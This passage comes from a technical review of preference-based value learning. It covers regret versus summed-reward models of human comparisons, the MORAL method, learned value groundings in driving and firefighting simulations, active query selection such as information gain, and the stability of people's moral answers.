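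Without the time limit, the stationary car could still set off and earn 5, so both cars would have a regret of 0 and the regret model would predict a tie. To explain why someone still prefers the car that moved, the analyst would have to add a penalty for delay.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The team removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%,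 so regret predicted answers better than summed reward did, but still could not predict any single answer reliably. Because the experiment gave people their goals in dollars, it shows how they apply a known reward to drives, which may differ from how they apply their own values.

The paper also compares what an analyst could learn from unlimited answers under each model. If people judge by regret, their answers determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. If they judge by summed reward, their answers may not determine one, even when the analyst uses the right model. Adding 2 to the reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a reward of −1 per step into +1, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid arriving. Fixing the grounding in advance prevents this error, because a reward defined as minus the fuel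 burned must be zero when no fuel is burned.

Error-free answers cause a different problem, because they show which result is better but not by how much. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10, while a safe action yields 0. People who judge by results will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. People's mistakes can reveal the size of the gap between two results, since people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

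These guarantees concern behaviour. A robot needs only a reward function with the right optimal policies, but different value weights can share the same optimal policies. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* makes a related point, following earlier work that includes *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). If people judge by regret and the analyst assumes summed reward, the fitted function approximates the negative of each action's regret instead of its reward. An agent that maximises this function still behaves optimally, but someone who reads it as a statement of values will be misled. In the example, it would score driving three blocks above standing still, and the person would seem not to mind driving.

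### Beliefs about what happens next

Comparing trajectories by regret requires knowing the best course of action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often don't know it, and that their mistakes then distort the inferred reward. Suppose a respondent prefers the car heading for a certain bridge because they believe the bridge is open. The analyst knows it is closed and assumes that the respondent knows too, so the analyst can only explain the preference by inferring that the respondent likes something about the road to the bridge.

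Marklund and Van Roy score a trajectory by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected plus the person's estimate of the reward still to come. The analyst fits both the reward function and these estimates to the comparisons, so a false belief about the bridge changes the estimates but not the reward function. The model also covers people who ignore the future, since their estimates are zero everywhere. Assuming that people judge trajectories by summed reward alone is riskier, because the fitted reward function is generally wrong if they do look ahead.

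The experiment used a grid of 25 cells and two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, far more than one person would answer. Learning was faster when both trajectories in each pair ended in the same cell, because the estimates of the future then cancel out.

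Recent papers still disagree about how to model these preferences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the bootstrapped return, while *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that people watching a clip can extrapolate from its last state and action. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument for regret to language models, where people may judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it seems to be heading.

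Value learning can avoid much of the dispute simply by comparing complete trips. If two drives have the same start and destination, and actions have deterministic outcomes, V(start) is the same for both and no reward remains at the end. The difference in regret then exactly equals the difference in summed reward, as Knox and colleagues point out. The choice between e1 and e2 is a comparison of this kind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses whole trajectories, partly because of Knox's results, and accepts that this makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. This difficulty affects learning the grounding but not the weights, which depend only on the totals once each road segment has its promotion scores.

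Even a comparison of complete trips can be ambiguous when luck is involved. One driver may choose the sensible road and get stuck behind an accident, while another runs a red light and arrives early. Someone who judges by results will prefer the second drive, while someone who judges by the drivers' decisions will prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

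In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to steer people towards a chosen preference model. Showing respondents the summed reward or the regret of each clip worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Training people to follow the model also worked, but when they had to apply the training to a new task in a follow-up experiment, their answers did not conform to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings. This takes the least effort, so an analyst should at least tell respondents whether to judge the outcome of a drive or the driver's decisions.

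### MORAL: components from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

Preference-based learning can also start from several reward functions and use comparisons only to balance them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this in two stages. In the first, the program learns one reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

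The second stage learns the weights on these components. The program starts with a prior that treats all non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally plausible. After each comparison of two trajectories, it multiplies the plausibility of every weight vector by the Bradley–Terry probability that this vector gives to the answer:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w).

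The earlier figure of 56% for the error-prone driver came from the same calculation. MORAL trains its policy on the average weights under this distribution, picks a new pair from the resulting behaviour, obtains another comparison and repeats these steps.

In one test, an agent had 75 time steps to rescue six people from a burning room and to fight the fire. The team learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 simulated demonstrations and wrote the reward for firefighting by hand. Simulated answers then favoured whichever trajectory saved more people and used firefighting only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. An agent trained by Christiano's method with 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The test gave MORAL an advantage, since it also had the demonstrations and the hand-written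 reward. The result still shows how much easier it is to learn two weights than an entire reward function.

The simulated answers followed a strict hierarchy, with lives first and the fire second, while MORAL fits a weighted sum. The two can agree in practice because, if a life has enough weight, no amount of firefighting possible in 75 steps can outweigh it. A fitted weighted sum therefore doesn't show that a person would accept every trade-off it implies.

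In another test, two simulated experts, one who helped people and one who cleaned floors, both avoided breaking vases. The team then gave 25 hostile answers that always favoured the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the two reward components were fixed and no mixture of them with non-negative weights gives a higher reward for breaking vases. Fixing the components would also prevent a respondent from expressing any legitimate value that the demonstrations had left out.

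MORAL's weights are also not yet value weights, because each one measures the influence of an expert. Each reward component represents everything one expert did, so the first expert's component combines helping people with protecting vases. The weights also depend on a scaling rule, which divides each component by the total reward earned by a policy trained to imitate its expert. Peschl and colleagues tested whether the agent's behaviour matched the answers, which is a reasonable test for an agent but doesn't establish anyone's priorities.

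More recent multi-objective work uses named values instead of experts. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, in a 2026 paper described by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, start from a known ranking of values rather than learning one, and train an agent to respect it while pursuing its own goals. The 2026 paper on societies by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues uses comparisons for both the weights and the grounding, while the two-route paper uses them only for the grounding.

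### When a learned grounding is good enough

To learn the grounding, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit a neural network for each value to comparisons of trajectories on that value. Each comparison records a graded preference y, calculated from the true promotion scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. For e1 against e2, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. They treat y as an exact measure of how much better one trajectory is, not as the probability of an answer. The log-odds of 0.57 are about 0.3, the difference between the two efficiency scores, so each comparison gives the network the exact difference in scores.

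Three propositions state what follows from such data.

- **Proposition 1** says that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, and the network fits the data as well as possible, then each learned score equals the true score plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory. This assumes that the network is able to represent the true reward.
- **Proposition 2** says that adding a constant to each value's scores, or multiplying the scores on all values by the same positive number, leaves every value system unchanged. Any set of weights will rank the trajectories as before.
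- **Proposition 3** covers trajectories that nobody has compared. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features of each step, then comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it exactly. With fuel, discomfort and time as the features, that means four trajectories.

The third result works because four trajectories give three independent differences, which is enough to solve for three unknown numbers. The trajectories are "well-chosen" if their differences don't repeat one another, as they would if every drive used fuel and time in the same proportion. The team notes that in practice nobody knows in advance whether the reward has this simple form, so data sets need to be much larger.

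The common multiplier in Proposition 2 is a demanding condition. Suppose the learned efficiency scores are twice the true ones, while the sustainability scores are correct. For the driver with weights (2, 1), the total becomes 2 × (−3.6) − 2.0 = −9.2 for e1 and −9.6 for e2. The preferred route changes from e2 to e1, although the learned scores still rank the two routes correctly on each value.

Graded comparisons prevent this by fixing the size of every gap, but people can't supply them to two decimal places. The team suggests having people rate both trajectories and converting the ratings into y. Ratings of 4 and 3 would give 0.73. On a scale twice as long, the same person might give 8 and 6, which would produce 0.88 and double the gap. Even with one scale for all values, a person may spread their ratings more widely on efficiency than on fairness, and that difference would affect the weights.

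### Firefighters and drivers

The team tested its method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible. Containing the fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows. This world has 1,200 states, and each trajectory lasts 50 steps.

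The other world is part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. A simple table sets the fuel use, discomfort and travel time for each type of road. For the same length, a primary road takes 12 units of fuel and 14 of time, while a residential street takes 20 and 67. But the primary road has 30 units of discomfort and the residential street has 1, because the team assumed that fast roads are less comfortable.

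The networks learned the grounding from 10,000 pairs of trajectories in the firefighter world and 7,000 in the road network. To test the result, the team took 1,000 random pairs, applied the same known weights to the true and the learned scores, and checked whether both ranked each pair the same way. Agreement was between 98.7% and 99.5% for firefighters, depending on the weights, and 100% for drivers. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because sustainability was defined as minus the fuel burned, which was also one of the network's three inputs, so the network only had to learn which input to use. The firefighter rewards are a better test because they follow rules that depend on the situation.

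The team inferred the weights from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes the policy they imply, and compares how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each state. If the agent uses quiet streets more often than the policy does, the algorithm shifts weight towards the values that quiet streets promote. It repeats this until the two sets of frequencies match. The team calculated the agent's frequencies directly from its true policy, which is equivalent to observing it for an unlimited time. With real drivers, an analyst would have to estimate them from a limited number of trips.

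For firefighters, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002, and the learned value systems ranked more than 99% of random pairs correctly. For drivers, the learned policy chose the same routes as the true policy from every starting point, apart from ties, but the learned weights were sometimes far from the true weights. The table shows six of the ten cases.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
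|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the method gives sustainability 15% of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to the correlation between fuel and time, which lets the algorithm move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing any route. The way the simulated agents chose probably contributed too. Drivers always took their best route, so any weights that rank the same routes first fit perfectly. Firefighters sometimes took worse actions, but took them less often the worse they were, so their behaviour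 also contained information about how much better one action was than another.

The method recovered the value priority ordering more accurately than the weights. In all ten cases, the learned weights correctly ordered every pair of values whose true weights differed. The margin is thin in the top row, where the learned weights are 0.447 for efficiency and 0.405 for comfort, although the true weight on efficiency is twice that on comfort. The ordering also depends on how the team scaled the three costs.

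The wrong weights matter once the driver faces a choice outside the usual routes. The driver would give up about 2 units of comfort for 1 unit of efficiency under the true weights in the top row, but only 1.1 under the learned weights. Suppose one route is better than another by 1 unit of efficiency, worse by 1.5 units of comfort and equal on sustainability. Its total is higher by 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 under the true weights, but lower by 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.16 under the learned weights. Asking the driver to compare these two routes could expose the error, but observing more trips to the same destination would not, because both sets of weights lead to the same routes there.

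## Choosing which comparisons to ask

One well-chosen pair of routes would expose the error in the driver's learned weights, while most other pairs would reveal nothing. In active querying, the analyst looks for such pairs during the survey by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers, so that the person has fewer to answer.

### The smallest number of answers

Ten values form 45 pairs, but a person who never makes mistakes doesn't have to judge them all. Ten values can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Each answer has two possible outcomes, so 21 answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ orderings, about 2.1 million. Any method therefore needs at least 22 answers for some orderings.

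The analyst can come close to this minimum by building the ordered list one value at a time. To place a tenth value among nine, the analyst first compares it with the fifth, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. This takes at most four answers, and ordering all ten values takes at most 25. In 1959, Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a more complicated method that needs at most 22.

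Choosing the pairs in advance loses most of this saving. Only a direct comparison can separate two values that are neighbours in the ordering, because every other value ranks either above both or below both. The analyst doesn't know beforehand which nine pairs are neighbours. Drawing pairs at random without repeats takes 41 questions on average to cover all nine, and has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of settling the ordering within 22.

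An analyst who knows the options' promotion scores can rank them with far fewer questions. Sorting 50 routes without any scores takes at least 215 answers. Suppose instead that the analyst knows the scores and the driver weighs only two values. Each pair of routes then has at most one break-even weight, the weight on efficiency at which the driver is indifferent between them. The 1,225 pairs divide the range of weights from 0 to 1 into at most 1,226 stretches, and all weights within a stretch rank the routes identically. The analyst can rank all 50 routes with 11 answers by always asking about the pair with the median break-even weight among those whose answers can't yet be inferred. Random questions would have to include the pairs whose break-even weights are closest to the driver's own weight on either side. If every pair has a break-even weight, it takes about 870 random questions to have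 an even chance of this.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that n items have known positions in a space of d dimensions and that a person prefers items closer to some ideal point. Ranking by a weighted sum is a special case. The number of possible rankings then grows roughly as n^(2d), far more slowly than n!. Their method takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already imply the result. On average it needs a constant multiple of d log n answers, whereas choosing pairs at random requires asking about almost all of them. With two or more dimensions, however, some arrangements of items require at least n − 1 answers.

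The proof assumes error-free answers, and repeating a question may not correct an error, because the same person may repeat the mistake. Jamieson and Nowak therefore propose a second version that decides the order of i and j by comparing both with several other items and taking a vote. They tested it on human judgements of the similarity of 100 sounds, which they placed on a two-dimensional map. The method used 14.5% of the pairs on average, and its rankings differed from the human judgements on 31% of pairs. A map fitted to all the data differed on 23%, so most of the error came from the map rather than from asking fewer questions.

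Named values have no known positions of this kind, so the minimum of 22 answers still applies to them. The Bradley–Terry model links the probabilities for different pairs, but Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) proved in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* that assuming it reduces the number of answers needed by at most a logarithmic factor when no answer is close to certain. Their method, which doesn't assume the model, compares each item with random opponents, tracks how often the item wins, and stops asking about it once its place is clear.

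The number of answers needed depends mainly on how close each preference is to 50/50. If someone prefers safety to comfort 80% of the time, the majority of seven independent answers is right with at least 95% probability. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same confidence takes about 270 answers. Active querying helps by asking more questions about the close comparisons. For ten values with evenly spaced win rates, the formulas of Heckel and colleagues imply that active querying finds the top value with about a quarter as many answers as asking about all the values equally, ignoring constants and logarithms. It doesn't reduce the number needed to order all ten, because each value is equally close to its nearest neighbour.

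The exception to this result matters for values because people may be nearly certain about some pairs. When answers are almost deterministic, a win over a middling value implies wins over everything below it, and methods that exploit this need on the order of n log n answers instead of n² log n. But these methods are fragile. In simulations with ten items, replacing some of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random numbers often made two of them pick the wrong top item, while the method without the assumption remained reliable.

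### Halving the range of weights

With two values, an analyst who can write the options can place the break-even weight anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and a question offers b units of sustainability in return for 1 unit of efficiency. A person whose weight on efficiency is w should accept if b(1 − w) is greater than w, so the break-even weight is b/(1 + b). If b = 1, the break-even weight is 0.5, and a single error-free answer shows which value has the greater weight in these units. Each further question can halve the remaining range. The table follows a driver with weights (2/3, 1/3).

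| Sustainability offered for 1 unit of efficiency | Break-even weight | Answer | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | refuses | 0.500 to 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.750 | accepts | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 1.67 | 0.625 | refuses | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 2.20 | 0.688 | accepts | 0.625 to 0.688 |
| 1.91 | 0.656 | refuses | 0.656 to 0.688 |
| 2.05 | 0.672 | accepts | 0.656 to 0.672 |

After six answers the range is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true weight. If the break-even weights were chosen at random between 0 and 1, reaching the same width would take 126 questions on average. With ten values, the analyst could compare each of nine values with the tenth in this way and estimate all the weights from 54 error-free answers.

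The first question determines the priority ordering, and the other five only refine the exchange rate. An analyst who needs just the ordering can stop after the first, provided that "1 unit" of each value is a meaningful amount.

### What makes an answer informative

Halving, like any method that rules out some of the possible weights entirely after each answer, fails when people make mistakes. The analyst then needs to measure how much evidence an uncertain answer provides.

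Suppose two options differ by d on efficiency, and the person picks the first with probability p. Raising the weight on efficiency by a small amount h raises the log-odds of that choice by hd, which changes p by p(1 − p)dh. The answer itself varies randomly, with variance p(1 − p). Information is the square of the change per unit of h, divided by this variance:

[p(1 − p)d]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)d².

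As with single scores, the first factor is largest for balanced questions, where p is near 0.5. The second factor grows with the square of the difference between the options, so a good question also compares options that differ widely. The table applies the formula to a driver with weights (2, 1). The last column shows how many answers would reduce the standard error of the efficiency weight to 0.2 if the analyst already knew the sustainability weight.

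| Efficiency difference | Sustainability difference | p | Information | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 10,000 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 3 | −6 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.022 | about 1,130 |

The driver finds the first three questions equally balanced, but the third is 900 times as informative as the first. In the fourth, one route is clearly better, so almost any plausible weights predict the same answer.

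Perfectly balanced questions can show that 1 unit of efficiency is worth 2 of sustainability, but not how consistently a driver chooses, because drivers with weights (2, 1) and (20, 10) would both choose the first option half the time. To estimate consistency, the analyst needs some easier questions. The most informative are those where the driver picks the better option about 92% of the time.

Large differences can also cause problems. A route that saves a lot of time but burns a lot of fuel may not exist, and the weighted sum may not hold over such a wide range. The analyst can't know p in advance, because it depends on the weights being estimated. This is the main reason to choose questions one at a time, using the current estimate to guess which pairs are balanced.

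### Volume removal

Rules for choosing the next question typically start from a probability distribution over the weights, like the one MORAL uses. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that chooses the question that removes the most volume from this distribution. For each candidate pair, the program averages the probability of each answer over all plausible weights. If an answer has an average probability of 0.7, receiving it keeps 70% of the volume and removes 30%. In the version MORAL uses, the program calculates how much volume each answer would remove, takes the smaller amount for each pair, and picks the pair for which that amount is largest.

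Suppose the weights on efficiency and sustainability add up to 1, and every weight on efficiency from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average probability of choosing e2 over e1 is 0.56, so an answer of e2 removes 44% of the volume and e1 removes 56%. The pair's score is the smaller of the two, 0.44. A trade of equal amounts of efficiency and sustainability scores 0.5, the maximum, so the rule ranks it higher. With error-free answers, the rule is the same as halving.

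Sadigh and colleagues applied the rule to simulated driving. Their program constructs new trajectories that obey the physics of the car, rather than choosing from a fixed list. It learned the reward faster than methods that were not active or did not construct their own trajectories. They also proved a bound on the number of rounds it needs and ran a user study.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identify a serious flaw in volume removal. If both options are identical, every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the pair gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on one with a lower score. Even then, it often proposes options that people can hardly tell apart. For example, a robot learning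 how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, may ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the greatest expected information gain:

information gain = H(average p) − average of H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. The first term is the analyst's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew the weights, because the person finds the question hard. The rule looks for questions whose answers the analyst can't predict but the person can give confidently.

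The table compares the two rules on trades of equal amounts of efficiency and sustainability, again with every weight from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

| Amount traded on each value | Volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical options) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish these questions. Information gain increases with the amount traded and would reach 1 bit, a full halving, if the person never made a mistake. The choice between e1 and e2 gains only about 0.018 bits, so it would take more than 50 such questions to match one error-free halving.

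In all four simulated tasks, which included driving and throwing objects into baskets, the program learned the reward faster with information gain than with volume removal. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but it led to only slightly fewer than random questions did. In user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions. A longer paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), also reports faster learning with information gain. These studies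 are good evidence for choosing information gain over volume removal, but they give less evidence about how much either rule saves compared with random questions.

Letting people answer "about equal" helps both volume removal and information gain. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with a formula equivalent to the Rao–Kupper model of ties. Identical options are no longer the best question under volume removal when this answer is allowed, because the analyst can predict that the person will probably call them equal. Learning was still faster with information gain in the simulations.

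Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The analyst sets a minimum gain for each question, higher for those that take longer to answer, and asks the question that exceeds its minimum by the most. When every question falls below its minimum, the analyst stops. Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking further ahead wouldn't change this decision, because no later question can be expected to bring more than the best one available now. If the minimum were 0.1 bits, the analyst would not ask for a choice between e1 and e2. The proof doesn't show how to set the minimum, so the analyst has to judge how much information justifies a minute of the respondent's time.

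Both rules optimize only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. According to Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, a sequence chosen this way is at least 95% as informative as the best possible sequence a third as long. The theorem does not account for sampling errors and assumes a finite list of candidate questions. The respondent has to wait while the program computes each choice, so some programs choose a batch of questions at once.

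### Minimax regret

A navigation program may not need to know the weights precisely if it only has to recommend a good route. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and others developed a rule for this that doesn't use probabilities. The program keeps every set of weights consistent with the answers so far. For each option, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most the person could lose by taking that option instead of the best alternative. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and asks questions that reduce that regret.

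With weights that add up to 1, e2 is better than e1 by 0.8 − 1.1w. Before asking any questions, the program recommends e2 because its maximum regret is 0.3, if the driver cares only about efficiency, compared with 0.8 for e1, if the driver cares only about sustainability. If the program then asks about a trade of equal amounts and the answer shows that w is below 0.5, e2 is better for every remaining weight and the regret falls to zero. If w is above 0.5, e1 has a slightly lower maximum regret than e2, 0.25 against 0.3.

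The program could instead ask the driver to choose between e1 and e2. Either answer would bring the regret to zero, though choosing e2 would leave the order of the two weights unknown. The best question therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to make one decision or learn a priority ordering. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes a similar point from earlier robotics research, that rules for reducing uncertainty about the reward function can be suboptimal, and the regret-based rule proposed there instead.

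In its basic form, minimax regret treats answers as error-free, so it has the same weakness as halving. It also optimizes for the worst case even when that case is very unlikely. Using a probability distribution over the weights avoids both problems but makes the results depend on the prior.

### Active querying in practice

MORAL can't search all possible pairs of trajectories, so it samples pairs from the agent's current behaviour and asks next about the one with the highest volume-removal score. In the firefighting test, ten such questions were enough to learn a trade-off that consistently saved everyone, though the agent spent less time on the fire than after 25 questions.

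Peschl and colleagues compared these questions with random ones in their other simulated world, where an agent has 50 time steps to deliver packages, help people and clean floors. The simulated answers favoured trajectories closest to a target mix, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned. With active queries, the agent's behaviour got closer to the target as the number of questions grew. With random queries it improved much less, and 50 of them gave a worse result than 25. The team suspects random queries did worse because the pairs come from the agent's current behaviour. Two random trajectories from the same agent tend to be similar, while active querying picks the pairs that differ most on competing goals. The advantage of active queries may therefore be smaller when an analyst can draw from a varied list of options.

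The team also found that replacing 10% of the simulated answers with random ones made the results much worse, but active queries with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random queries with no random answers. However, these random mistakes differ from those of a person who wavers on the hardest questions.

Chen, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, used information gain to choose questions for real people on an explicitly moral subject. They asked 33 people recruited online to compare policies for distributing a cure among six groups, including the elderly, caregivers and essential workers, during an imaginary epidemic. Each person answered 20 questions, and the inferred priorities agreed well with the reasons people wrote down. But the model had 12 unknown numbers, a weight for each group and a threshold above which further cures for that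 group no longer counted. Twenty two-way answers provide at most 20 bits, fewer than two for each number, so the estimates must have relied heavily on the model and the prior. The study shows that people can answer such a survey, but it doesn't show that choosing the questions helped, because the team reports no comparison with random questions.

### When random questions do as well

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions behind active querying. A person's preferences must be stable and unaffected by the order of the questions, the analyst's model must be able to represent those preferences, and the answers must not be too noisy. Keswani and colleagues suspect that moral preferences often violate these assumptions, and they simulated the effects of such violations.

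Each simulated person had a weight between −1 and 1 for each of several features, such as a patient's years on a waiting list. They answered up to 50 comparisons, and the program fitted a weighted sum to the answers. Accuracy was the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the fitted weights predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people. The team compared random questions with two active methods. The simpler one chose the pair that the current fitted weights rated most nearly equal, and the Bayesian one chose the pair that maximised information gain.

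When preferences were stable, both active methods beat random questions. The team then simulated people who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some began to consider only their most important feature or a random one, some went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. It overtook random questions again within ten answers when people narrowed to their most important feature after ten answers, and within 20 when they switched to entirely new weights. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the survey.

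If a person's priorities change, their old answers distort the fitted weights under any method. With active querying, those answers also affect the choice of new questions, so the program keeps choosing pairs that would be informative if the old weights still held. Choosing questions at random avoids this second problem. People's priorities may well change, since participants in a study of kidney allocation often weighted patients' features differently from one session to the next.

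The second set of simulations gave people preferences that a weighted sum couldn't represent. Some simulated people used a decision tree, with rules such as giving priority to everyone under 50 regardless of their exact age. For these people, active querying did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and the Bayesian method was only marginally better when there were many. Other simulated people gave a feature more or less weight depending on another feature, or used features that the program didn't know about. Active querying kept its advantage when there were few such complications, but the advantage shrank as more were added.

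When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, asking more often about one pair can change the fitted gap between another pair, as the example with A, B and C showed. Active querying asks different people different questions, so two people with identical preferences could end up with different weights because they answered an early question differently. This problem may not be visible in accuracy scores, but the analyst could check for it by asking everyone some of the same questions.

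The benefit of active querying depended on the source of the noise. When the simulated people had fixed weights but made random errors in comparing the totals, the Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels, with a clear advantage after as few as 20 answers. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, active querying had almost no advantage at any noise level. The formula for information helps explain why. Large differences between the options outweigh an error of fixed size, but they also multiply any variation in the weights, so when the weights vary, offering larger differences increases the noise as much as the signal.

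These results come from simulations and depend on how much the team assumed people change. They are a reason to test active querying on a particular population, but not to abandon it. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight if preferences are likely to settle during the survey, and using a broader model that allows features to interact. They also propose comparing active querying with a fixed set of questions that worked well for earlier respondents. A fixed set may be harder to beat than random questions, and it would give everyone the same survey.

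### Choosing whom to ask

In a large consultation, the main limit may be how many people an organiser can contact again. Liscio and colleagues studied this problem using the Dutch energy consultation. Of its 1,376 participants, 876 gave a total of 3,229 written reasons for how they had divided their points among the policy options. A language model predicted which of five values each reason expressed. The program could then produce two rankings of a participant's values, one from the points and one from the reasons.

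The team proposed contacting the people for whom these two rankings differed most. They measured the difference with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for every pair of values in opposite order and 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking. With five values, it ranges from 0 to 20. In each round, the program selected the 39 people with the greatest distance, obtained the correct values for their reasons and retrained the language model. The team simulated these contacts using labels that human annotators had already assigned.

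The strategy did no better than selecting 39 people at random, or than the standard method of selecting the reasons the language model was least certain about. All three approached the best achievable performance once the model had learned from about 30% of the reasons. One explanation is that the strategy tended to select people who had written very little. Someone who gives one reason mentions few values, so most of their values are tied in the ranking based on reasons, and that ranking is far from the one based on points. Large distances were also common, averaging 8 even with the correct labels, so a large distance didn't reliably indicate a mistake worth correcting.

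Asking people for their reasons made more difference than selecting whom to ask. Two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, rankings that combined points and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as rankings from points alone. The evaluators saw the same reasons as the program, which favours the combined rankings. They also agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged.

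## When one person's answers waver, tie or form a cycle

An analyst who reads a value priority ordering off one person's answers relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The person has an ordering of the values, and it stays the same while they answer.
2. Answers that go against the ordering are random errors, which are more common when two values are close.
3. Any two values are comparable, so one ranks higher or they rank equally.
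4. Nothing else that affects the answers changes from one question to the next.

If all four premises hold, the value that usually wins a comparison ranks higher, and enough answers will reveal the whole ordering. But each premise can fail while the fitted scores still look normal. Most of the evidence on moral answers comes from asking which of two patients should get a kidney, so it concerns priorities among features of patients rather than among named values.

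### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people choose between two kidney patients in 60 comparisons per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people would be less likely to recognise them. For each repeated comparison, the team measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often.

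In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, stability was at least 99% for three comparisons with an obvious answer and between 86% and 88% for three that divided the participants. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six comparisons.

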